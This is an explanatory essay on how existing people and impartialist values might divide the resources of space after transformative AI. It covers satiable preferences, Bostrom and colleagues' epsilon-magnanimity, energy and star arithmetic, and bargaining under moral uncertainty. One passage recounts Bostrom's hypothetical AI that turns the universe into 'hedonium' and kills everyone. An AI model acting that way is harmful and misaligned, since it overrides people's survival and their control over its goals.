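# Satiable preferences and a generous share of cosmic resources for everyone alive

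## The argument and its premises

Transformative AI is AI that can replace almost all human labour, including research, and so greatly speed up economic growth and technological progress. It could make it possible to settle space with self-copying probes. The accessible resources, also known as the cosmic endowment, are all the matter and energy that probes leaving the Solar System could ever reach as the universe expands. Moral views differ on whether to use these resources for the roughly eight billion people alive when the technology arrives or for the far larger number of beings who could live later if somebody chose to create them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and several co-authors have argued that people on both sides could get nearly everything they want, because meeting the wants of people now alive would take only a small share of the resources.

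### Two families of moral view

On a person-affecting view, what matters is how things go for people who exist, or who will exist whatever anyone chooses. If a couple could have a happy child, the child's future happiness gives them, on this view, no moral reason to have the child, since nobody is worse off if they don't. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, summarize this view with a slogan they credit to the philosopher Jan Narveson: "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people".

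Almost every future person's existence depends on what people choose now. As Bostrom (2003) pointed out in *Astronomical Waste*, an action with large effects on the future also changes which sperm fertilises which egg, so different policies lead to different people being born. *Infinite utility* (2021) uses a standard example, in which a society must either conserve a natural resource or use it up. Using it up makes life poorer for centuries. But the people who live in those centuries would never have been born under conservation, and if their lives are still worth living, depletion was not bad for any of them. A view that counts one outcome as better only if it is better for at least one individual must then permit depletion. In practice, person-affecting views therefore rank outcomes by the interests of people already alive ("existing people").

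Many readers will object to the strict version, as Shulman and Bostrom expect, because it leaves no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of later generations. Milder versions give existing people extra weight without always putting them first. The argument can work with these versions, since it only requires existing people to have some special claim.

An impartialist view gives equal weight to the good of every being, whenever it lives, including beings who exist only if someone creates them. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) describes the underlying thought as a reason to make the world better "from an impartial and universal point of view". The best-known view of this kind is total utilitarianism, on which agents should maximise the sum of well-being. Bostrom supposed in 2003 that about ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, so to a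 total utilitarian, a person who keeps such a star as a private estate is keeping that many people out of existence.

Digital minds, meaning AIs or copies of human brains that run on computers and may matter morally, make the comparison more lopsided. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways such minds could draw more well-being from a unit of resources than humans do. For instance, they could need fewer resources to stay alive, or think thousands of times faster and so live more subjective years per calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with such superhuman efficiency a super-beneficiary. Once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian would transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish as soon as it stopped being useful, an outcome that someone who cares first about existing people will find monstrous.

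### The premises

The argument for thinking that the two sides can share runs as follows.

1. The accessible resources are vast.
2. What existing people want for themselves is satiable, meaning that some finite amount of resources satisfies it fully or almost fully.
3. That amount is a minute fraction of the accessible resources.
4. Everything left over can go to what impartialists value.

Therefore both sets of values can be almost fully satisfied from the same stock. They are, in a word, resource-compatible.

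Shulman and Bostrom give the clearest worked example. Policy A gives all resources to humans, policy B gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B. For an ordinary human, they suggest, C may be 90% or more as good as A, because total wealth would exceed today's by many orders of magnitude. So C looks attractive in advance to almost anyone who might otherwise lose. If the losing side in a contest gets nothing, the utilitarian should prefer the contest to C only when more than 99.99% sure of winning, and the humans only when more than about 90% sure. The 99.99% figure follows from how C divides the resources, but the 90% figure is a guess about human psychology, and premise 2 depends mostly on that guess.

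Different kinds of evidence bear on each premise. Premise 1 depends on physics and astronomy, including how fast probes could travel, how soon cosmic expansion will carry galaxies out of range, and whether another civilisation has reached them first. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) cite an estimate of 10^18 to 10^20 reachable stars, assuming there are no other civilisations.

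Premise 2 is a claim about people, so it can be checked against surveys of how much they say they want, data on income and well-being, what the very rich do with money they could hardly spend on themselves, and experiments on rank. Rank matters because some goods are positional, meaning that their value to the owner depends on having more or better than others, and growth cannot give everyone the top position. The premise also has to hold for existing people if they come to have enhanced minds and live for many thousands of years.

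Premise 3 seems to rest on dividing the resources needed to give eight billion people lavish lives by the total stock, but two kinds of want could complicate this calculation. The first is for non-replicable goods, those of which no equivalent copy can be made, such as Earth itself. More galaxies would not increase the supply of Earths. The second is for security. How much a person needs to feel safe may depend on how much everyone else has, so models of conflict are relevant to this premise.

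External preferences are a problem for premise 4. These are preferences about what other people have or do, or about how resources that are not one's own are used. Someone who wants distant galaxies left untouched objects to premise 4 however well she lives herself. Bargaining theory and the written proposals for a division are relevant to whether the parties would make such a deal and keep to it. The deal may also fall short for impartialists. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from the claim that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the achievable value. If that is right, handing over 99.99% of the galaxies is not enough, because somebody also has to put them to the right use.

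### Satiable, diminishing and linear preferences

A preference can show diminishing returns without being satiable. It shows diminishing returns when each further unit of resources adds less value than the one before, but it is satiable only if further units eventually add nothing. Bostrom and colleagues think most people have diminishing returns to power and would much rather have certain control over their own life than a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. The expected number of lives is the same in both cases, so for such people the later lives must be worth less than the first, though not necessarily nothing.

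A satiable preference has a ceiling, and a modest share of resources brings its owner close to it. Diminishing returns alone don't make a preference satiable. Suppose a person's life improves by the same amount each time her wealth doubles. Each improvement takes twice as much wealth as the last, but there is no limit to how much her life can improve. If she held 0.01% of a fortune, acquiring the rest would double her wealth about thirteen more times. She might be "nearly satisfied" at 0.01% if she had already benefited from hundreds of doublings, but not if she had benefited from only twenty.

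Bostrom and colleagues move between diminishing returns and satiability. They write of using a small part of GDP to nearly max out values with diminishing returns "over reasonable expenditure brackets", and a page later of "resource-satiable values". Treating the two as equivalent is harmless within ordinary budgets, but it needs a separate defence when the range runs from a salary to a galaxy.

With a linear preference, twice the resources are always worth twice as much. Total utilitarians are the usual example, since twice as many stars can support twice as many happy lives. But linear preferences don't have to be moral. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* raises the possibility of people who develop nearly linear, purely selfish wants, such as "collecting galaxies like stamps".

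The compromise works because one party is satiable and the other is linear. The linear party gives up one ten-thousandth of the stock and loses one ten-thousandth of what it cares about, while the satiable party gets nearly everything it wants. Two linear parties cannot make such a deal, because whatever fraction one gains, the other loses.

### From "Astronomical Waste" to the Milky Way preserve

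Bostrom's 2003 paper is mainly about the effects of delaying space settlement. Until space is settled, stars burn without supporting anyone, and he estimated the loss at more than ten trillion potential human lives per second, even if all of those lives were biological. He concluded that total utilitarians should focus on reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential) rather than on speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses little compared with never settling space at all, and cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

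Bostrom then asked the same question for a person-affecting utilitarian. If no one then alive would survive to use cosmic resources, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of about six billion lives. He considered that a disaster roughly comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease. If some of those people might survive, the answer depends on how much astronomical resources would benefit them. Bostrom thought it unwarranted to put the chance of such survival below about 1%.

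Bostrom was torn on whether the returns to extra resources fall sharply above some level. Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. Yet advanced technology could turn resources into longer subjective lives and greater mental powers, and Bostrom saw no clear reason why the returns to those must fall sharply too. This is one of the better reasons to doubt premise 2, and it appears in the paper that first compared the two families of view on cosmic resources.

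The conflict Bostrom described in 2003 was about timing. A generous division of resources does not remove it, because two views can be resource-compatible and still disagree about when to build the technology that supplies the resources. The person-affecting view favors speed because people die while they wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers that view alone. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) and 1,400 years with it. Launching immediately then gives a higher life expectancy than never launching, as long as the chance of killing everyone is below about 97%. An impartialist, for whom the whole future is at stake, would refuse those odds if waiting could improve them.

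Bostrom considered dividing the universe in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined an AI that maximises pleasure by converting the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and that kills everyone in the process. He suggested instead setting aside the Milky Way for humans and animals and converting the rest. A hundred billion galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure, which he judged nearly as great a good "in fractional terms".

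Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, attacked that phrase. The choice makes a difference only inside the Milky Way, he argued, so what happens elsewhere is irrelevant to it. Inside the Milky Way, sparing humanity might mean 10^24 thriving beings where there could have been 10^45 happier ones. To excuse this by pointing at the other galaxies is like excusing a murder on the ground that seven billion people remain unharmed. (Haggstrom admits to sharing Bostrom's preference for the preserve. He denies only that it is consistent with placing great weight on morality.)

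The objection succeeds against a total utilitarian who can decide alone. Policy C is worse than policy B by an enormous absolute amount, so such a person has no utilitarian reason to choose it. The fraction of resources lost matters when the outcome is uncertain, because a 1% chance of losing everything is an expected loss a hundred times as large as a certain loss of 0.01%. The same holds, with complications, for someone who is unsure which moral view is correct. The argument therefore shows that sharing is a good compromise for impartialists who may not get their way, but not that they would choose it if they faced no opposition.

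### Cornucopia and epsilon-magnanimity

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn circulated a first version of their paper as *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* (2016), revised it in 2018 and published it in 2020. They ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change the policies that people with many different outlooks already favour, and they do not defend a moral theory. One special circumstance they identify is "cornucopia", an economy so rich that a small part of it could meet a great many goals almost completely.

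The first illustration is an economy in which 5% of world GDP would give every human being a basic income of $40,000 a year plus futuristic health care. World output would have to grow by a factor of 50 to 75 from its 2017 level, which is about six doublings and requires no resources from other galaxies. The second illustration compares two states that might give 0.1% of GDP in foreign aid. The gift would hardly matter if the state were poor, but an extremely rich state could give everybody on Earth an excellent life with it. Whether the rich state gives 0.1%, 1% or 10% might matter much less than whether it gives anything.

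Meat illustrates the same point about motives. A planner who cares mostly about consumers and slightly about animals will allow factory farming while the alternative is expensive, but will discourage it once GDP is high enough. The more a planner cares about animals, the sooner she will discourage it, but a planner who doesn't care about them at all never will.

Today it may be best to encourage higher levels of altruism. But Bostrom and colleagues conclude that when resources are vastly abundant, the most important thing is to minimise the probability that altruism ends up at zero, though more generosity would still be welcome. They call the desired condition epsilon-magnanimity, after the mathematical symbol for a very small positive quantity. Under this condition, widely unopposed values that take few resources to satisfy get the tiny share they need. Epsilon-magnanimity could arise because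 many actors with different values each keep some influence, or because one overwhelmingly powerful actor happens to be a little generous.

They offer three grounds for wanting it.

- Many present stakeholders would rank such a future higher, above all those whose modest wants lose out today only because resources are scarce.
- It is prudent under moral uncertainty, that is, uncertainty about which moral view is correct. Powerful actors who give some small probability to a cheap moral claim can honour it at trivial cost.
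- Actors who wish to be charitable, or who merely wish "to not be a complete jerk", have reason to make a special effort to secure it.

These grounds would persuade different people. The first would persuade an actor who has to care what others want, but would do little to persuade one who can ignore them. The other two would persuade even an actor with total control, provided that the actor has some moral doubt or some kindness. None of the three would persuade one who has neither, which is why Bostrom and colleagues treat the zero case as the one to prevent.

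The principle covers only values "to which there is little objection aside from cost-based considerations". A decent income for everyone easily meets this condition, as do most community and artistic projects. A wish to see heretics punished does not, even though granting it might take almost no resources, because the heretics object to the punishment itself. What existing people want for themselves should mostly qualify, but their external preferences often won't.

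Bostrom and colleagues also include every living person for a separate reason, which is fairness. Building superintelligence exposes all of humanity to risk, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI, so fairness requires that she receive a commensurate part of the benefit if things go well. Epsilon-magnanimity supports a floor because providing one would take so few resources, whereas under the fairness argument her share is compensation for the risk. A 0.01% share split eight billion ways might or might not be the right amount for that.

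### Welfare and ownership

The four premises concern how well people's lives go and how far their wants are met, but leave open who owns the accessible resources. Shulman and Bostrom observe that many duty-based moral theories regard giving away one's own possessions as admirable but optional, and redistributing other people's possessions as forbidden, even when the recipients would gain far more. On such theories, judging policy C requires knowing who owns the resources as well as how they are divided. If the people alive at the transition jointly own the cosmos, C takes 99.99% of their property, and it is wrong to call the part they keep generous. If nobody owns it, the same 0.01% may be a gift, or a first claim that they are entitled to make. The distribution of well-being is the same in both cases. If true, the premises would give joint owners a reason to agree to C, since the owners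 would lose little by it, but wouldn't justify imposing C without asking them.

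## How large a small share would be

Premise 3 is that lavish lives for everyone alive today, about 8.3 billion people, would take only a tiny fraction of the accessible resources. Energy is a convenient unit for testing this because computers, robots and factories all run on it.

### Earth's sunlight

Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author on digital minds, starts with the sunlight that reaches the top of Earth's atmosphere, about 2 × 10^17 watts. Capturing 5% to 10% of it would yield 1 to 2 × 10^16 watts, or 1.2 to 2.4 million watts per person. Shulman rounds this to a million, which is several hundred times what the average person uses now.

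A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a human body on about 100. If computers and robots become as efficient as biology, a million watts per person could power 50,000 brain-equivalents of AI, 10,000 human-sized robots, or a mix of the two. Shulman values the AIs' work at $100 an hour, which is less than millions of Americans earn. At that rate, an AI working all 8,760 hours of the year would do $876,000 worth of work, and 50,000 of them would do about $44 billion worth. (Shulman rounds the yearly figure up to a million dollars and gets $50 billion.) These figures use today's wages, and people wouldn't necessarily be better off in proportion, since nobody would pay $100 an hour for something so abundant.

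The estimate depends heavily on energy efficiency. Shulman thinks an Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, may do about as much computation as a brain, but it draws around 700 watts. At that efficiency, a million watts would still run a large staff of about 1,400 brain-equivalents.

Bostrom and colleagues work in dollars instead. Their basic income of $40,000 for each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 comes to $304 trillion a year, which would be 5% of world output if output were about $6 quadrillion. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates and $128 trillion after adjusting for local prices, which gives their growth factor of 50 to 75. That is about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings would take 210 years at that pace. The economist Robin Hanson expects output to double every year, or even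 every month, once human brains can be emulated, in which case six doublings would take between six months and six years.

Such an economy would fit on Earth. If energy use grew 75-fold along with output, it would still be under 1% of the sunlight that reaches the planet. But the human share in Shulman and Bostrom's policy C is 0.01%, far below 5%. For the same income to take that small a share of output, the economy would have to be 500 times larger again, and it would need more power than all the sunlight Earth receives unless it also used energy more efficiently.

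### The Sun

The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Divided equally among 8.3 billion people, that is about 4.6 × 10^16 watts each. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) puts humanity's present use at about 12 trillion watts, and broader definitions of energy use give about 20 trillion. Even on the higher figure, each person would have over 2,000 times as much power as all of humanity uses now.

A million watts for each person alive comes to 8.3 × 10^15 watts, or one part in 46 billion of the Sun's output. The wealth that Shulman describes on Earth would therefore leave almost all of the Sun's output for other purposes.

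Capturing a star's output would take an enormous number of solar collectors. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe how machines could build them out of Mercury. The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels, which power mining on the surface. They launch the mined material into orbit and turn it into more collectors, which beam back power for more mining. Growth is exponential, so under the paper's assumptions Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. If the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable power, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, each person's share would fall to about 1.5 × 10^16 watts.

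### How far probes could reach

The expansion of the universe limits how far beyond the Solar System humanity could ever reach. The space between groups of galaxies is stretching, and on the standard cosmological model the stretching will speed up until distances double every 12 billion years. A signal sent today at the speed of light will therefore never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, which Ord puts at 16.5 billion light years. Astronomers can observe regions now 46.4 billion light years away, because the light set out when everything was closer together. The reachable sphere is therefore (16.5/46.4)^3, or about 4.5%, of the observable volume. Ord estimates that it contains 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars.

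A probe travelling at a constant fraction of light speed can go only that fraction of the distance light can, and the volume within its range is proportional to the cube of that distance. At 10% of light speed, it can reach only a thousandth of the matter that light can. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), an informal essay whose author says he is not a physicist, uses the same rule and gives 72% at 90% of light speed and 97% at 99%.

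But keeping a constant speed is difficult. As space expands, a coasting probe slows relative to the galaxies it passes, so it would have to stop and accelerate again along the way to keep its speed. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes that only coast could reach 116 million galaxies if launched at 50% of light speed, 762 million at 80% and 4.13 billion at 99%. Dropping from 99% to 50% loses about 97% of the galaxies, whereas the cube rule predicts a loss of 87%. The essay's 72% is probably too high for the same reason, since its author doubts that probes could carry enough energy to maintain their speed.

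Nobody could ship an industrial economy to billions of galaxies, but a small self-replicating machine could build one on arrival from local rock and sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a 30-gram replicator, with an acorn as one of their models, and take an upper bound of 500 tons from a detailed 1980 design. With the small replicator and fusion rockets for braking, each probe would weigh 15 tonnes at launch. Sending two to every galaxy in range at 80% of light speed would take six hours of the Sun's output, allowing for losses. With the 500-ton replicator, it would take 11,400 years of output.

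Much of that energy goes into launching the fuel for braking. In *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, probes instead slow by magnetic drag against charged particles near their destination, so each craft needs a total mass of only 50 tonnes. The essay allows for 100 to 1,000 probes per galaxy, because most might fail, and estimates that trillions of launches would use about 0.1% of the Sun's energy over a few thousand years.

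Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design. The number of probes needed for one to arrive rises exponentially with the density of dust. They calculate that reaching the furthest galaxies at 99% of light speed would take about 31 probes per galaxy. Ten times as much dust would raise that to 31^10, or nearly 10^15. They conclude that this much dust would make travel beyond the Local Group, the Milky Way and its nearest companions, problematic. That may be too pessimistic for slower probes. At 80% of light speed, their formula gives fewer than two probes per galaxy, and only about a thousand with ten times the dust.

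### One star each

Bostrom and colleagues estimate that 10^18 to 10^20 stars are available. Giving everyone alive one star would take 8.3 billion stars, about one part in 10^8 of the low estimate and one part in 10^10 of the high one. They cite Armstrong and Sandberg for the range, but that source counts galaxies, not stars. Multiplying its galaxy counts by 250 billion, its figure for the number of stars in the Milky Way, gives higher totals.

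| Stock | Stars | Fraction taken by one star each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Milky Way only | 2.5 × 10^11 | 1 in 30 |
| Bostrom and colleagues, low | 10^18 | 1 in 1.2 × 10^8 |
| Bostrom and colleagues, high | 10^20 | 1 in 1.2 × 10^10 |
| Armstrong and Sandberg, 50% of light speed | 2.9 × 10^19 | 1 in 3.5 × 10^9 |
| Armstrong and Sandberg, 99% of light speed | 1.0 × 10^21 | 1 in 1.2 × 10^11 |
| Ord, limit at light speed | 10^21 to 10^23 | 1 in 1.2 × 10^11 to 1 in 1.2 × 10^13 |

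Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, so counting stars exaggerates the energy available. Ord estimates the total power of the reachable region at 4 × 10^46 watts, which is about 10^20 Suns. If everyone's star had to be as bright as the Sun, the share required would be about one part in 10^10, even on his larger star count.

If travel between galaxies is impossible, giving everyone alive one star would take about 3% of the stars in the Milky Way. That share is small but not negligible, and stars close to Earth are scarcer. Premise 3 is much more likely to hold if each share is a standard of living, since a million watts for everyone would take only a tiny fraction of one star's output.

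Policy C is far more generous than giving each person one star. With 10^18 to 10^20 stars in the stock, 0.01% of it is 12,000 to 1.2 million stars per person.

Most of this wealth could never be sent home. A probe that travels more than about 8 billion light years, half the reachable distance, can never send back even a light signal. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* estimates that settlers could beam only 1 to 8% of the accessible energy back to the Milky Way's neighbourhood. People who want to enjoy their share without leaving would draw on that smaller stock. Even if it amounted to only 1% of the energy of 10^18 stars, giving everyone alive one star's worth would take less than a millionth of it.

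All these estimates also assume that nobody else has claimed the stars. If other civilisations held 99% of them, giving everyone alive one star would take a hundred times as large a fraction of the remaining stars, or between one part in a million and one part in 100 million on Bostrom and colleagues' range.

Armstrong and Sandberg reversed their calculation to count the galaxies from which a civilisation could already have reached Earth. There are more than 2.5 million for launches two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million for launches five billion years ago at 99% of light speed. Yet there is no visible sign that anyone came. Civilisations may be extremely rare, in which case the stock is unclaimed. But Armstrong and Sandberg also mention that some limit on technology may prevent such voyages for everyone, in which case most of the stock is out of humanity's reach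 too.

### The cost of waiting

Sharing could also delay the probes' departure if existing people reserve the resources that become available first, and galaxies move out of reach during any delay.

The reachable sphere has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year per year. For small changes, a sphere's volume shrinks proportionally three times as fast as its radius, so the sphere loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year (3 / 16.5 billion), or roughly three galaxies. Ord puts the loss at 0.02% after a million years, 2% after 100 million and 20% after a billion.

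Each year of delay means losing three galaxies, but Ord (2020) argued in *The precipice* that the proportion lost is what matters. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by one part in 5 billion, or improves what people do with each galaxy by that much.

Stars also burn fuel while nobody uses them. Bostrom stressed this loss in 2003, but it may be small too. According to *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, only about 0.1% of the mass that stars fuse becomes capturable energy, while matter falling into a rapidly spinning black hole could release up to 42% of its mass as energy. For a civilisation that drew its energy from black holes, the whole era of stars would have used up only a few percent of a galaxy's supply.

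To an impartialist, giving everyone a star is about as bad as a short delay. The equivalent delay ranges from five months if there are 10^20 stars to share to 42 years if there are 10^18.

If existing people kept 99% of the Sun's output and left 1% for launching probes, the six-hour launch would take 25 days and the 11,400-year launch would take 1.14 million years. In the slower case, the loss from the delay could reach about 0.02% of the stock, twice the entire human share under policy C.

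The bad case is easy to avoid, though, because existing people could live lavishly on far less than 99% of the Sun. If they insisted on keeping the whole Solar System, a single probe could go to a neighbouring star and start the larger launch from there. A star ten light years away would take a century to reach at a tenth of light speed, and dismantling a planet there would take another three decades. That delay would reduce the cosmic resources within reach by about one part in 40 million.

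These losses are small only if no nearby group is racing to launch first. If two groups launch equally fast probes from the same place, the earlier probes arrive first everywhere, so a year's delay could leave the later group with no galaxies. To keep the losses from waiting small, the groups need to agree on who gets what before anyone launches. The risk of extinction before launch could also matter far more than the galaxies lost to cosmic expansion. If that risk is one in a million per year, the expected loss from it is 5,000 times as large as the loss from cosmic expansion.

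### What the arithmetic leaves open

None of this shows that the technology will exist. *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow 2012) traces the idea back to at least 1980, and Carl Sagan and William Newman published a critique in 1983. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that humans will eventually be able to do whatever nature does and that machines can take over any task that anyone can perform. Living cells are good evidence that self-copying machines are possible, but much weaker evidence that a complex machine can cross intergalactic space for billions of years and still work when it arrives. The cosmology could also be wrong, and Ord warns that his limits may not apply if the expansion of space is not accelerating.

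The figures also don't show where people's wants stop. Suppose again that someone's life improves by the same amount with every doubling, this time of her energy supply instead of her wealth. Going from today's average of roughly 1,400 watts to the output of one Sun takes about 78 doublings. If the 8.3 billion instead divided all 10^18 to 10^20 stars equally, each would get a further 27 to 33 doublings (treating every star as a Sun). One star each would therefore provide only 70 to 74% of the possible improvement.

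Under policy C the figure would be 87 or 88%, close to the 90% that Shulman and Bostrom suggested. The percentages depend on taking present energy use as the starting point, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, someone with such wants could reasonably accept policy C and turn down a single star, even though the star would make her richer than anyone has ever been.

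## How someone unsure between moral views would divide resources

Giving everyone alive one star would take between one part in 10^8 and one part in 10^10 of the accessible stars. Person-affecting views favour the gift, while total utilitarianism counts against it. Suppose someone finds both views partly convincing and has to divide the resources on her own. (Trade between people with different values raises further problems.) Her credence in a view is her degree of confidence in it.

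Someone unsure between moral views could act on the one she thinks most likely, but the result would then depend on how she counts views, as Newberry and Ord (2021) point out in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. If she had 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten variants (9% each), and 10% in egoism, she would have to act as an egoist, although she is 90% sure that egoism is wrong. The rule also ignores how much is at stake on each view. Other methods are meant to address both problems.

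### An example with near and distant resources

Let x be the share of near resources, such as the Solar System and its neighbours, that goes to cosmic values like total well-being. Let y be the share of distant resources that goes to them. Everyday values, like family life and a familiar Earth, get the rest. Suppose the two sets of values score each division as follows:

- Everyday values: U = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)
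- Cosmic values: U = x + 100y

Everyday values and cosmic values can each score at most 101. Splitting everything equally (x = y = 1/2) gives each a score of 50.5. Giving all near resources to everyday values and all distant ones to cosmic values (x = 0, y = 1) gives each a score of 100, which is 99% of the maximum.

The example assumes that everyday values hardly depend on distant galaxies, which is a claim about people and could be false. It also assumes that cosmic values hardly depend on nearby resources, which is safer because those resources are a tiny part of the total.

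### Maximising expected moral value

To maximise expected moral value, someone unsure between moral views multiplies each option's value on each view by her credence in that view, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest sum. Standard decision theory treats uncertainty about facts the same way.

In the example, this method gives near resources to everyday values unless her credence in cosmic values is above about 99%, and distant resources to cosmic values unless that credence is below about 1%. Almost anyone who is unsure would therefore choose the division that yields 100 each.

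But adding the scores only makes sense if they are in the same units. If one unit of cosmic value is worth more than 100 units of everyday value, someone with equal credence in both views should give everything, including Earth, to cosmic values. Philosophers disagree about whether there is any fact about how units compare across moral views.

### Scaling the views

One response is to put the views on a common scale before adding their scores. Range scaling does this by giving each view's worst available option a score of 0 and its best a score of 1. The two scores in the near-and-distant example are already on a common scale, since both run from 0 to 101.

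Under range scaling, giving everyone a star is worthwhile even for someone with very little credence in the person-affecting view. Suppose that value on this view rises in proportion to the gift until everyone has a star, and then stops rising. Giving the stars raises value on this view from 0 to 1, and lowers value on total utilitarianism by at most 1/100,000,000 of its range. The gift therefore has positive expected value unless the person's credence in the person-affecting view is below about one in 100 million.

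Newberry and Ord report that the leading study of scaling methods favours scaling by variance, which measures how widely a view's values are spread across the options. The weights this gives depend heavily on which options are included. If the options are all the possible divisions of resources, nearly all of them give existing people at least a star each, so the person-affecting view's values hardly vary. Scaling up that small variance gives the view about 5,000 times the weight it gets from range scaling. But if the options are only Shulman and Bostrom's three policies for humans and super-beneficiaries, the two methods give nearly the same weights.

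### A moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) proposed imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. He called this "a kind of metaphor" and said it left a lot open. Newberry and Ord filled in some of the rules. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose compromises, then vote in the belief that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. If the delegates knew this, a majority would have no reason to bargain.

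In one example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours pork pie. The rest of her credence is in views that condemn eating pork, and one of them, at 10%, also condemns eating clams. She would probably have lentil curry because none of the delegates representing these views strongly objects to it, even though many would prefer something else.

The same rules favour Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. Suppose 60 of 100 delegates are total utilitarians and 40 put existing people first. Under the lottery, the utilitarians expect 60% of what they want and the others 40%. If 0.01% of resources went to humans instead, the utilitarians would get about 99.99% of what they want and the others about 90%, on Shulman and Bostrom's estimates. Both groups do better with the compromise than the lottery as long as the delegates for existing people make up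 between 0.01% and 90% of the parliament. The two groups might still find a different deal that both prefer or bargain over the exact share, and Newberry and Ord don't specify how such bargaining would end.

### Nash bargaining between views

Bargaining theory gives a more precise answer with the Nash solution, the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would have with no agreement. A deal in which two parties gain 4 each therefore beats one in which they gain 2 and 6, because 4 × 4 = 16 is more than 2 × 6 = 12.

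Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat each view as a bargainer and raise its gain to the power of one's credence in it:

(gain on view 1)^(credence in view 1) × (gain on view 2)^(credence in view 2)

In the near-and-distant example, suppose that her credences are equal and that resources are split equally if there is no agreement. Giving near resources to everyday values and distant ones to cosmic values raises each score from 50.5 to 100, so the product of the gains is 49.5 × 49.5, or about 2,450. If everyday values also got a tenth of the distant resources, the gains would be 49.6 for everyday values and 39.5 for cosmic values, and the product would fall to about 1,959.

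She reaches this result only if she decides about both kinds of resources together. If she considers near resources alone, and no agreement means the worst outcome for each view, the product is largest when she splits them in half, and the same is true of distant resources. Two separate decisions therefore give each view 50.5 instead of 100.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. They consider it a serious flaw, since nobody can settle a whole lifetime's choices at once and any smaller package seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, reply that the package should contain whatever plans a person can decide on at the time. That seems good enough here, because someone dividing the cosmos could easily consider near and distant resources together.

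It is harder to say what "no agreement" means when the bargainers are moral views within one person. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that there is a correct answer, and they suggest choosing whatever definition makes the method work well. No agreement could mean the worst available outcome for each view, or a lottery that picks one view to decide everything, with each view's chance equal to one's credence in it. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead give each view a share of the resources equal to one's credence in it. They like this because it implies that a donor unsure whether to fund deworming pills or soup kitchens should split her money between them, which they think is right.

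The table applies these versions to someone with equal credence in total utilitarianism and a person-affecting view. In one column, existing people are fully satisfied with one star each. In the other, their lives improve by the same amount each time their energy doubles, over the 105 to 111 doublings between today's use and an equal division of all the stars.

| Method | Existing people's share if a star each is enough | Existing people's share if every doubling helps equally |
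| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value, common range | One star each | About 1.3% of the stock |
| Nash, no agreement means the worst outcome for each view | One star each | About 1.4% |
| Nash, no agreement means a lottery | One star each | About 1.5% |
| Nash, each view owns half | Up to half the stock | Half |

The first three methods nearly agree. If the two views are resource-compatible, it makes little difference which of these methods she uses. If every doubling of their resources helps existing people, they get over 100 times the 0.01% that Shulman and Bostrom suggested, but more than 98% of the stock still goes to total utilitarianism.

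The division is very different if the representative of existing people owns half the stock. That half contains far more than a star for each of them, so if a star each is all they want, she has nothing to gain from a deal. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a man is unsure whether morality requires him to give his savings to a malaria charity or merely permits it. They conclude that he may either give everything or give only the utilitarian view's share and buy a car with the rest. By the same reasoning, the representative may either release the surplus stars or keep them for existing people. If every doubling of their resources makes existing people better off, she would refuse to release any.

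So bargaining theory supports a small share only if the starting point is not ownership in proportion to credence.

### What a small fraction costs in lives

Suppose the accessible resources could support a billion people at a time around each of 10^18 stars for ten billion years. If each person lived for a century, that would be 10^35 lives. Between one part in 10^10 and one part in 10^8 of those resources could support 10^25 to 10^27 lives. Giving everyone alive a star would therefore use resources that could otherwise support about 10^15 to 10^17 lives per recipient.

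She could instead take the expected value without any scaling, so that a life's worth of well-being counts the same on both views. Even if having a star made each recipient's life as valuable as a million ordinary lives, the total gain would be about 8 × 10^15 lives. For the gift to have the higher expected value, she would need to be at least 99.9999999% confident that total utilitarianism is false. It doesn't matter that the gift uses only a tiny fraction of the available resources, because this method adds up lives. Bostrom and colleagues describe honouring moral claims as prudent under moral uncertainty when doing so gives up little value, but on an unscaled linear view a star for everyone gives up a lot.

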